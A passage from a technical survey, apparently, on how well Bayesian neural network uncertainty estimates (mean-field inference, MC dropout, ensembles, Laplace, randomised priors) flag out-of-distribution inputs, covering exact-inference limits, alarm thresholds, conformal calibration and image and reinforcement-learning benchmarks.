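One remedy is to fit a normal distribution that includes correlations between the weights. In the workshop paper's one-dimensional test, this produced a larger spread in the gap, but the spread at the data was slightly too large. The method is hard to scale because a full table of correlations for ten million weights would have about 50 trillion distinct entries.

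A version that needs less computation keeps an independent width for each weight and adds a few shared directions in which many weights move together. Le Folgoc and colleagues tried this on their ten-bump problem, where mean-field inference had a KL divergence of 3.2 from the exact posterior. One shared direction reduced the divergence to 1.7, but two and four raised it to 3.8 and 4.2, and it fell to 0.8 only with all ten. More flexible distributions should fit at least as well, so training evidently failed to find the best ones.

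The linearised Laplace approximation avoids this search. An engineer trains an ordinary network, then replaces it with its linear approximation around the trained weights. The features of this linear model are the derivatives g(x) of the network's output with respect to each weight, and the formula from the previous section applies:

epistemic variance at x = g(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ g(x)

The inverse of A includes correlations between all the weights, and the formula gives the variance without any stochastic passes. Drawing weights from the same normal distribution and running the original network with them works much worse, because the sampled networks often fit the data badly.

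These are the results on Naval for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. They show the average log probability of the held-out outcomes, where higher is better:

| Method | Ordinary test examples | Middle third held out |
|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting network | 5.5 | −260 |
| Mean-field inference | 5.8 | −385 |
| Normal distribution with all correlations | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Linearised Laplace | 6.4 | −15.7 |

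A score of −385 means that the errors were typically almost 30 times the standard deviation the model had predicted. Linearised Laplace did far better but was still badly overconfident. The distribution with all correlations handled the gap best but scored much lower on ordinary examples, which Foong and colleagues attribute to difficulties in optimisation. With linearised Laplace, the computation needed to invert A grows with the cube of the number of weights, and ReLU units make the spread jump because their derivatives jump.

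### Working with functions instead of weights

Another approach is to state the prior directly over functions, for example as a Gaussian process, and fit an approximation in that space. An engineer can more easily say how quickly stopping distance should vary with load than what distribution each network weight should have. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022) explain in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* that the ELBO can be useless as a training objective here, because the KL divergence between two distributions over functions can be infinite even when both seem reasonable. This happens, for instance, if the approximation generates functions to which the prior gives no probability.

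Wild and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which remains finite in their setting. A deep network can supply the mean prediction, while the uncertainty comes from a kernel, as in a Gaussian process. They report state-of-the-art results on standard regression datasets and two image collections. The theoretical drawback is that maximising the new objective no longer finds the approximation with the lowest KL divergence from the exact posterior.

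Moving the objective into function space doesn't help if the approximation stays the same. Some function-space methods still use independent normal weights, so the limit on mean-field inference with one hidden ReLU layer applies to them too.

Osband and colleagues get variation between functions by adding a random one to each member of an ensemble. Their method, randomised prior functions, works as follows:

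1. Create a network with random weights and never train it.
2. Add noise to the training outcomes, or resample the examples.
3. Train a second network so that the sum of the two networks fits this altered data.
4. Repeat with new random draws for each member.

Training makes each ensemble member's second network compensate for its random one at the data points, so the members' summed outputs agree there. In gaps between data, training does not constrain these sums, so the members can differ.

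For linear models with normal noise and a normal prior, this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior if training also penalises the squared trained weights by the right amount. In the three-bump model, the middle bump has no data, so the trained part stays at 0 and the sum equals its random prior draw, with a variance of 1. At an outer bump with four observations, the sum is (16 × the average noisy outcome + the prior draw)/17, with a variance of 1/17. Both variances match those of the exact posterior. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and the members are separately trained networks rather than stochastic passes through one.

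### Filling the gap with invented data

*Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) changes the training data instead, treating the distribution that produced the examples as the unknown quantity. For each network, the method assigns random importance to the real examples and adds invented ones, with inputs scattered over the whole region of interest and outcomes drawn at random. It then trains the network on the mixture. Real data outweighs the invented examples where it is plentiful, but in a gap each network fits a different set of invented examples.

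Vashishtha tested this on two-dimensional data arranged in a ring with an empty centre, using ten sampled networks per method. The measure was mutual information in nats, not the standard deviation:

| Method | Networks compared | On the ring | In the empty centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | draws from one network | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| MC dropout | passes through one network | 0.16 | 0.36 |
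| Deep ensemble | separately trained | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Randomised priors | separately trained | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Invented data | separately trained | 0.18 | 1.41 |

Bayes by Backprop, a mean-field method, was slightly more confident in the hole than on the ring, as the earlier experiments would suggest. MC dropout's uncertainty was more than twice as high in the hole as on the ring, so it does not always stay confident in gaps.

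The figure for invented data is high partly because Vashishtha gave the invented outcomes a standard deviation of 1.5, while the noise in the real data had one of 0.3. If the networks' predictions in the hole varied as much as the invented outcomes, the mutual information would be ½ log(1 + 1.5²/0.3²), or 1.63 nats, which is not far above the measured 1.41. A smaller standard deviation for the invented outcomes would have given a lower figure with the same real data.

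The method also requires the engineer to know in advance which region of inputs matters. Fifty invented examples per network covered a square well enough, but they would be very sparse across Naval's 14 inputs. Training the ten networks took 5.9 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for MC dropout, which uses one trained network for all its passes.

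## Would exact Bayesian inference flag every unfamiliar input?

Mean-field inference and MC dropout often miss a rise in variance that the exact posterior has in gaps between data. But Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that even perfect samples from the posterior would not disagree on every OOD input.

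They give a counterexample with just two hypotheses, g and h, whose predictions differ for every input. Suppose h always predicts a stopping distance one metre longer than g, the two start equally probable, and measurements have a noise of 0.1 metres. A single stop on concrete that matches g makes h about e⁵⁰ times less probable than g. The spread of predictions is then practically zero for every input, including the wet ramp, even though the inference is exact. Bayes' theorem only reduces the weight of hypotheses that fit the data badly. Whether the remaining ones disagree about the ramp depends on what the prior contained.

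### Which kernels follow the data

A neural network's prior contains far more than two functions. Henning and colleagues studied such priors with exact inference by using the Gaussian-process limit of infinitely wide networks, in which each architecture has its own kernel.

In a longer follow-up, D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain why the squared-exponential kernel suits detection. They rewrite the earlier variance formula as

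variance at x = k(x, x) − [β₁(x) k(x, x₁) + … + β_N(x) k(x, x_N)]

where the multipliers β depend on x and the training inputs. For this kernel, k(x, x) is the same everywhere, and each k(x, x_n) is a bump centred on a training input. Adding up such bumps is a standard way to estimate how common inputs are in each region, known as kernel density estimation. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs. The analogy is loose, because with noise of 0.1 a single observation already removes 99% of the variance at its own location. The variance shows whether there is data nearby better than it shows how much.

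For a ReLU network, the prior variance differs between inputs and the kernel does not depend on distance, so the analogy fails. This is easiest to see in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, a single input and no offsets. With the weight variances used earlier, its kernel is x·x′/2 if x and x′ have the same sign, and 0 otherwise. One measurement at x = 1, with noise of 0.1, changes the spread as follows:

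| Input | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.99 |
| −0.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |

The measurement has no bearing on the function at −0.1, but the spread is smaller there than at the measured input because all the functions in the prior were already close together near zero.

D'Angelo and Henning found similar behaviour with 20 training points in two clusters on a plane. Infinitely wide ReLU networks fitted the points well, but the spread of their predictions did not follow the clusters. With a cosine non-linearity, which gives a kernel close to the squared exponential, the spread followed the clusters much better. Networks of bell-shaped units also did well near the data, but their spread shrank further out, as in the earlier bump example.

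They then sampled finite networks with HMC, using five chains of 5,000 steps. Even at moderate widths, the spread resembled that of the corresponding infinite network, so the problem is not limited to infinite networks. With training data on two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not become clearly more uncertain in the empty centre or between the rings. Foong and colleagues had seen the exact variance rise between two clusters, so exact inference can give higher uncertainty in gaps between data, but whether it does depends on the prior and on how the data is arranged.

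The results on images were less clear. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, then tested them on pictures of clothing. With the ReLU kernel, some clothing pictures had a smaller spread than some test digits, but across all pairs of a clothing picture and a test digit, the clothing had the larger spread 99.5% of the time. The figure for a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale 5 was 97.9%, so the kernel with the better theoretical justification was slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images. D'Angelo and Henning point out that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity, and that some unfamiliar images are closer to the training images than some test digits are.

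### A model of outputs, not of inputs

A BNN models outputs given inputs, p(y | x, w), and has no estimate of how common an input is. Suppose an engineer added a model of the inputs, p(x | v), with its own parameters v and an independent prior. The probability of the data would then split into two factors:

p(data | w, v) = [p(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × p(y_N | x_N, w)] × [p(x₁ | v) × … × p(x_N | v)]

Bayes' theorem would update w from the first bracket and v from the second. All the information in the data about how common an input is would go into v, which a BNN does not have. The training inputs still affect the spread, but only because they are the points where someone measured an output.

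McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, conclude that training a network on more city streets does not prepare it for country roads. They also point out that many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. A robot trained under white ceilings may drive just as well under black ones. If every sampled network ignores the ceiling, their predictions should agree, and a large spread would only make the robot stop needlessly.

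### A shared false cue

Sampled networks can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose warehouse staff put out a warning sign whenever the floor is wet. The robot's camera records the sign as +1 if present and −1 if absent. It also records the sheen of the floor, as +s if wet and −s if dry. The outcome is +1 for a long stop, which happens on wet floors, and −1 for a short one. The model is

f = w₁ × sheen + w₂ × sign

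with a standard normal prior on each weight. After 100 stops with noise of 0.3, during which the sign always matched the floor, the robot comes to a wet floor where someone forgot the sign. The correct answer is +1. The exact formula for Bayesian linear regression gives:

| Strength of the sheen, s | Spread in training | Forecast without the sign | Spread without the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
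| 0.1 | 0.030 | −0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | −1.00 | 0.036 |

If the two cues are equally strong, the data determines only the sum of the weights. The sampled models divide this sum in different ways, so their predictions differ once the cues conflict. With a sheen of 0.01, a model using only the sheen would need w₁ = 100, which the prior makes practically impossible, so nearly all the models rely on the sign and confidently predict a short stop. The inference is exact in every row, so better sampling would not help.

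In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) added a false cue to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ten pixels revealed the class of every training image, but the test images lacked this cue. A convolutional BNN sampled with HMC classified 64% of the test images correctly, compared with 49% for a single conventionally trained network and 73% for an ensemble of ten. Averaging over the posterior therefore reduced the reliance on the false cue but did not remove it. The test measured accuracy and log-likelihood, not the spread of predictions, so it doesn't show whether disagreement would have given a warning.

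### Directions that training never varied

The main finding of Izmailov and colleagues is about inputs that were constant during training. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, which the network receives as zero. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it doesn't affect the fit, and its posterior is the same as its prior. The same holds for any weighted sum of inputs that never changes in training.

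If noise later brightens those dead pixels, each sampled network multiplies them by random weights. Izmailov and colleagues used a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for the weights of their MNIST networks. If 100 dead pixels rise from 0 to 1, they add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the input of each hidden unit. Averaging over networks does not cancel this out, because a ReLU unit whose input would have been 0 now outputs about 0.4 on average. Conventional training with weight decay instead pushes the unused weights to zero, so the network ignores the pixels.

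This can greatly reduce accuracy. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a 20-layer BNN sampled with HMC was over 5 percentage points more accurate than a single conventional network, but on the most heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the conventional network. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, simulated fog reduced the accuracy of a BNN with a heavier-tailed prior to chance, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%. The BNNs performed better on rotated or shifted digits, which mostly preserve the constant relationships between pixels.

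The random weights are partly an advantage for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because they make the sampled networks' predictions differ on an unusual image. Weight decay has removed these weights in deep ensembles and MC dropout, which keeps them accurate but also means that some pixels have no effect on any network's prediction. If an image is unfamiliar only in its corners, the networks' predictions will therefore vary about as much as they do for an ordinary image.

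Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This prior made BNNs competitive with deep ensembles on many corrupted images. It gave no improvement on the images with the false cue, because the ten pixels did vary in training and the prior allowed them large weights. The prior should also shrink the spread of predictions for inputs that change unusually in the low-variance directions, so some of the gain in accuracy probably comes with worse detection of unfamiliar inputs.

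### Generalising or detecting

D'Angelo and Henning argue that such a trade-off may be common. They fitted two Gaussian processes to 35 noisy points from a sine wave, one with a squared-exponential kernel and one with a periodic kernel, which assumes that the function repeats. The periodic kernel halved the squared error on held-out points, from 0.029 to 0.014, and made the training data about 60 times as probable. But it forces the function to repeat exactly, so the spread of its predictions is the same a thousand periods beyond the data as within it.

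A bound on the error for new data supports the argument. The bound includes a penalty for the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, so it favours a prior concentrated on the right kind of function. Detecting unfamiliar inputs, however, requires a prior varied enough for its functions to disagree with one another far from the data.

One example and a bound do not show that the conflict is general. The conflict also matters less for judging whether a prediction is supported than for recognising unfamiliar inputs. If the function really does repeat, the data and the prior together support the distant forecast and the small spread is appropriate, but the spread stays small even if the repetition stops.

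### Choosing a better prior

The strongest defence of BNNs is that engineers can choose a prior other than the default. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) gives another reason to avoid the usual priors. Large BNNs that use them lose the ability to learn layered representations of data as they turn into Gaussian processes.

One alternative is to choose a prior over functions and adjust the network to match it. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) do this in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* by making the non-linearities trainable. They found that even a BNN with one wide hidden layer could match the desired priors. D'Angelo and Henning caution that methods of this kind match the prior only over a region chosen in advance. In their example, the network's functions lost the intended behaviour outside that region, where unfamiliar inputs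 may appear.

Vashishtha's method of adding invented examples has the same limitation.

A spread that rises on many unfamiliar inputs can be useful even if it is not guaranteed to rise on all of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, although its advantage can depend on how the two sets of images differ. A measure based on whether the networks' top-ranked classes agree worked less well because it is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class.

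### Adding a density model or a feature distance

Since a BNN has no estimate of how common an input is, an engineer can train a separate density model on the inputs alone. McAllister and colleagues tried this with data from a small remote-controlled car, training their models on about 53,000 short motions in one building and testing them on 29,000 in another. The car signaled for help if the predicted time to a collision, minus a multiple of the spread, fell below two seconds. A version based on density alone signaled for help whenever the density model assigned the camera image a low probability.

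They also combined the two approaches. A generative model compressed each camera image into 32 numbers, each with some uncertainty. It then drew several random samples of these numbers and turned each sample into an image resembling the training building. The collision predictor processed each of these images with randomly drawn weights. If the floor colour was unfamiliar, the generated images could show different floor colours but lead to the same forecast, while an unfamiliar obstacle could appear as different objects and make the forecasts vary.

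The table gives the percentage of crashes averted when the car drove itself for half the time or 90% of the time:

| Method | 50% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 23.6 | 7.6 |
| One network with fixed weights | 85.3 | 50.7 |
| Passes with a learned dropout rate | 82.0 | 56.8 |
| The same passes on regenerated images | 88.9 | 56.6 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 89.6 | 65.2 |
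| The same ensemble on regenerated images | 91.4 | 64.0 |

Calling for help based on density alone did worse than calling at random, which would avert about half the crashes at 50% autonomy. An unusual image is often no more dangerous than a familiar one. Regenerating the images was useful when the car could ask for help often, but not when it had to drive itself 90% of the time.

Even a perfect density model may not be the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but familiar inputs have mean 0 and unfamiliar ones have mean 2. Under the correct density for familiar inputs, a random unfamiliar input is less probable than a random familiar one in 86% of pairs. A badly wrong model, centred far to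 the left of both groups, raises this to 92% because it treats larger numbers as less probable. The best way to score inputs depends on where the unfamiliar ones come from, which an engineer rarely knows in advance.

Another option is to measure distance in a trained network's last hidden layer. A common method measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features usually vary. This avoids comparing raw pixels, but the network may have discarded the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance could detect dogs. It scored 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, because the training task had not required the network to tell cats from dogs. In tests on larger networks, keeping only the most useful features improved detection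 by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar images, and features chosen for one collection of images made detection worse on others.

### Disagreement that shrinks with scale

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks disagreed less, both in MC dropout with 30 passes and in ensembles of ten. One might expect more disagreement, because more weights allow more ways of fitting the same data. On MNIST, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected a peak. In that range, using it to distinguish photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was worse than guessing. Accuracy did not fall in the larger networks, so checking it would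 not have revealed the problem.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble whose members it has already averaged. If separate networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.9, averages of 64 such networks have a standard deviation of only 0.11, even though the members disagree as much as before. Kirsch demonstrated this by dividing 24 image classifiers into groups and averaging the predictions within each group. With larger groups, the averages disagreed less, and their disagreement was slightly worse at detecting house numbers.

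Kirsch looked for hidden ensemble members inside a single wide network by training masks that selected ten different parts of it. The predictions of these parts differed from one another almost as much as those of ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the parts' combined predictions were worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's class probabilities. Kirsch regards the results as consistent with the explanation but not as proof of it.

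Detection does not always get worse when disagreement falls. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, detection improved slightly as the network got wider, even though mutual information fell. Christensen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in larger image classifiers. Unfamiliar inputs can still have higher mutual information than familiar ones after all the values have shrunk, but a large network's values may never reach an alarm threshold set on a small one.

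Exact inference doesn't necessarily have this problem, since even an infinitely wide BNN can keep its full prior spread for inputs far from the training data. So the shrinkage in these experiments probably comes from how dropout and ensembles produce their networks.

Li and colleagues make a different argument, which does apply to exact inference. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior narrows to one set of weights, so disagreement vanishes even on unfamiliar inputs. They illustrated this with an approximate posterior over the last layer of an image classifier. As the training set grew, its detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened toward that of a single network. The argument holds if the data eventually determines every weight, as it can in a last layer with fixed features. But the weights attached to MNIST's black corner pixels keep their prior distribution however many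 digits are in the training set.

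## How well does the standard deviation detect unfamiliar inputs in tests?

Neither approximate nor exact inference guarantees a larger standard deviation on every out-of-distribution input, so experiments are needed to measure how often it rises. These experiments need a rule for deciding from the standard deviation whether to flag an input.

### From a spread to an alarm

A dynamics model usually has several outputs, each with its own spread. Suppose the warehouse robot's model predicts the distance travelled in metres and the change of heading in degrees. On familiar inputs held out from training, the typical spreads are 0.02 metres and 1.5 degrees. On a new input they are 0.08 metres and 1.8 degrees. The square root of the sum of their squares is 1.80 for the new input and 1.50 for a typical one. The fourfold rise in the distance spread barely affects this total, because the spread in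 degrees is a much larger number.

Dividing each spread by its typical value first gives ratios of 4 and 1.2. Their root mean square is 2.95, compared with 1 for a typical input. An engineer could instead use the larger ratio, 4, which rises more when only one output is unfamiliar. But with hundreds of outputs, one ratio will often be high by chance.

The alarm also needs a threshold. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, use this procedure:

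1. Train a BNN and set aside some familiar examples.
2. Run T stochastic passes on each of these examples and record the spread.
3. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and put the threshold at the 100(1 − α)th percentile of the recorded spreads.
4. Flag any new input whose spread is above the threshold.

With 2,000 held-out examples and α = 0.05, the 100 largest spreads lie above the threshold. Ancell and colleagues point out that nobody knows beforehand what spreads future unfamiliar inputs will have, so the threshold has to come from familiar ones. It therefore controls how often familiar inputs are flagged, but not how often unfamiliar ones are.

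### Two error rates and one summary

The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the alarm flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate, with one point for each threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the earlier comparison, clothing pictures had a larger spread than handwritten digits in 99.5% of pairs, so the AUROC was 0.995.

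A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs or raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of familiar and OOD inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.90. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar inputs then detects only 57% of OOD inputs, and a threshold that detects 95% of OOD inputs flags 43% of familiar ones.

Many papers also report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD inputs. Finding that threshold requires labelled OOD inputs, which an engineer rarely has before deployment.

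### What conformal calibration guarantees

With a small correction, the percentile rule gives an exact guarantee on the false-alarm rate. Suppose an engineer has the spreads of 99 held-out familiar inputs and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. If a new input comes independently from the same source, its spread is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks in the combined spreads. Only the top five ranks lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. For n held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the spread at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. At α = 0.05, this is the largest spread when n = 19, and no recorded spread is high enough when n is smaller.

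This method is called conformal calibration. Its guarantee on the false alarm rate depends only on the ranks of the scores, so it holds for any score, however poor. An alarm that compared a random number with the threshold would also have a 5% false alarm rate, but it would detect only 5% of OOD inputs.

The same idea can put error bars on forecasts. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for uncertainty methods, describes conformal prediction as a layer added to any model to return a set of outcomes likely to contain the true one. For the robot, an engineer could take 99 held-out stops on concrete and divide each forecast's error by its spread. If the 95th smallest ratio is 2.4, the mean plus or minus 2.4 spreads will contain the actual distance in at least 95% of new stops on concrete. This works even if every spread is ten times too small, because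 the ratios are then ten times as large. Conformal calibration can therefore correct the arbitrary scale that a hand-picked dropout rate gives the spread.

The guarantee does not hold on the wet ramp. A stop there does not come from the same source as the 99 stops, so its ratio need not be equally likely to take every rank. If all the sampled networks extrapolate in the same way, the mean might be 0.8 metres and the spread 0.02 metres. The calibrated range would then be 0.75 to 0.85 metres, but the robot might need 2.5 metres to stop. Calibrating on more stops on concrete would not help.

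### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a robot processes 10,000 inputs, of which 2% are OOD, and its alarm has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 70% detection rate:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Familiar | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Only 140 of the 630 flags, or 22%, are correct. Among the accepted inputs, the share of OOD inputs has dropped from 2% to 0.6%. Whether that is a good result depends on the consequences of each error. The 490 needless flags may be tolerable if a flag makes the robot slow down for a second, but if each one calls a technician, the staff will probably start to ignore them.

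A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs. Under the same assumption of normal scores, cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would lower the detection rate to about 44%. Of the 186 flagged inputs, 88 would be OOD, and another 112 OOD inputs would go unflagged.

Benchmarks often use equal numbers of familiar and OOD inputs. With 5,000 of each, 93% of the original alarm's flags would be correct. The AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of OOD inputs, so it can't be used to tell how many flags will be wrong in use.

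### Tests on images

Ancell and colleagues tested the spread itself, using a mean-field BNN and 100 passes per image. They trained the network on 10,000 images to estimate the brightness of a spot in small, noisy, computer-generated images, half of which had no spot. They set the threshold to allow 5% false alarms. To create OOD images, they either turned random pixels black or white, or blended in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

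Detection improved with the number of corrupted pixels. At most levels of corruption, the BNN's detection was comparable to that of a second network trained specifically to tell real training images from artificial imitations. The BNN detected fewer of the photographs than this second network did. The paper contradicts itself about how many, reporting first that the flagged share levelled off at 60 to 70% and then that 60 to 70% went unflagged. On either reading, the BNN missed at least 30% of the photographs at a 5% false alarm rate, although they look nothing like a spot on a noisy background.

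Among familiar images, the spread was highest for those with spots of medium brightness, which look very different depending on where the spots are. These images probably cause false alarms more than 5% of the time, since the 5% rate is an average over all familiar images.

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, compared BNNs with ordinary networks when training data is scarce. They trained both on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The BNNs used mean-field inference and 500 draws of the weights. The OOD images showed clothing, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts, and characters from 50 alphabets. None of the scores was the standard deviation, but mutual information likewise measures only disagreement between draws. These are the AUROCs averaged over the four OOD collections,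 with each network's accuracy on digits:

| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, BNN | Ordinary network, entropy | BNN, predictive entropy | BNN, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84% | 93% | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 88% | 95% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 97% | 98% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

With 500 images, the BNN also classified much better, which might explain part of its lead in detection. With 5,000 images, the accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, but the BNN still detected unfamiliar inputs far better.

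The entropy of the class probabilities from the ordinary network trained on 500 digits did worse than guessing on the characters from 50 alphabets. Its AUROC was 0.15, so the network's predictions were usually more confident for those characters than for digits. Raina and Schmah got an AUROC of 0.99 from the same network by measuring how far its raw class scores were from those of the nearest training images. The network's outputs therefore contained the necessary information, but the entropy did not capture it. With only 500 training images, the distance score also beat every Bayesian score on the letters in various fonts.

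On CIFAR-10 photographs, Raina and Schmah started from a network already trained on ImageNet and used 5,000 further images. The Bayesian advantage nearly vanished, with predictive entropy averaging 0.91 compared with 0.90 for the ordinary network's entropy. Mutual information fell to 0.69. The best Bayesian result, 0.93, came from averaging the raw class scores over the draws and taking the highest one, which does not measure disagreement among them. Raina and Schmah suspect that the prior caused the poor result for mutual information. It was a single normal distribution for each weight, built from the pretrained network, whereas the digit networks had a more flexible prior. If the prior keeps all the draws close to the pretrained weights, their predictions will differ little.

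A study of galaxy images shows how easily one could credit MC dropout with another method's success. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained a classifier on nine galaxy shapes and used about 15,000 images of other kinds, such as merging and irregular galaxies, as OOD inputs. They compared an ordinary classifier, one that scores each class by the image's distance from a learned typical example, and the same distance-based classifier with 50 dropout passes. The distance-based classifier without dropout rejected nearly 90% more OOD galaxies than the ordinary one at the same acceptance rate for familiar galaxies. They did not test dropout without the distance-based scores, so the study can't show whether dropout alone would have helped.

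Adding dropout does not appear to have improved calibration, although they also credit it with doing so. The average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 0.0095 for the ordinary version, 0.0026 for the distance-based one and 0.0033 after adding dropout.

### Tests on agents

MC dropout did poorly in early tests on agents. In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on a grid of 12 by 4 cells to walk from a random start in the left half to a random goal in the right half. They then swapped the start and goal sides. The agent's network predicted the total future reward of each action, and they measured the variance of this prediction across ten dropout passes.

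During training, the variance was sometimes higher in the swapped grid but later lower, so no single threshold would have worked throughout. Learning the dropout rate from the data did not prevent this. Sedlmeier and colleagues also tried a network with ten output layers that shared hidden layers but each trained on a different random part of the data. The ten output layers disagreed more in the swapped grid throughout training, and adding randomised prior functions widened the gap. The test covers one simple task and reports average uncertainties, not detection rates.

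*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physics of two standard control tasks and used the standard deviation of the agent's outputs as the detection score. In Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, MC dropout had mean AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.71 over five training runs, and ensembles of separately trained networks had 0.77 and 0.88. These means come from different physics changes, which include five times normal gravity for dropout and ten times for ensembles, so part of the gap may come from easier tests. In Pendulum, which has a continuous range of actions, dropout scored 0.61 to 0.68 and ensembles about 0.57 to 0.60.

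*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) replaced the agent's observations with pure random noise as the OOD inputs. MC dropout and ensembles detected even this noise poorly in three control tasks. Two other methods did very well. One puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features, and the other, PostNet, estimates how common an input's features were in training. Unlike dropout and ensembles, both have theoretical guarantees that uncertainty rises far from the training data.

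More recently, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They introduced nine kinds of fault a third of the way through each run, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered dynamics. MC dropout was not among the detectors. The closest one measured how much separately trained networks disagreed about the next state. The averages for five of the detectors over all nine faults were:

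| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Steps until alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction error | 0.87 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics of recent steps | 0.84 | 38% | 49 |
| Estimated density | 0.73 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.72 | 64% | 132 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.65 | 74% | 109 |

The detector with the best AUROC was among the slowest to raise an alarm. Its alarm threshold was the highest score on held-out familiar data, and many faulty steps scored below that threshold, though higher than normal steps. A run with no alarm counted as a delay of 334 steps, the time left after the fault began.

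Prediction error has an advantage over ensemble disagreement because it compares the predicted next state with the real one. A planner can't use that comparison to choose an action, since the real state is known only after the agent acts. Ensemble disagreement is available before then.

Many of these faults also change the outcome of an action without making the input unfamiliar. If an engine suddenly becomes stronger, the first state and action after the change may be ordinary, and networks trained on the old dynamics will predict the same wrong next state. Their predictions can diverge only later, once the fault has brought the spacecraft into unusual states. The same applies to Cartpole, where a single observation does not reveal the strength of gravity. Low AUROCs on such tests are therefore partly due to using the spread to detect something other than missing data.

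Mittag and colleagues also found that drift in detector scores over a run can inflate results for agents. In runs without any fault, several detectors, including ensemble disagreement, separated late steps from early ones with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68 because their scores drifted as the spacecraft descended. The table avoids this problem by comparing each faulty step with the same step of a normal run. The drift is also a problem for conformal calibration, because steps from different stages of a run are not interchangeable.

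### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how far the OOD inputs are from the training data. In LunarLander, the prediction-error detector had an AUROC of 0.61 when every movement was 15% larger than normal, and 0.93 when every movement was 120% larger. Image researchers distinguish near-OOD from far-OOD collections for this reason. For CIFAR-10, for example, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) treats CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with other classes, as near and pictures of house numbers as far. Raina and Schmah's best score for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.85 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on pictures of textures.

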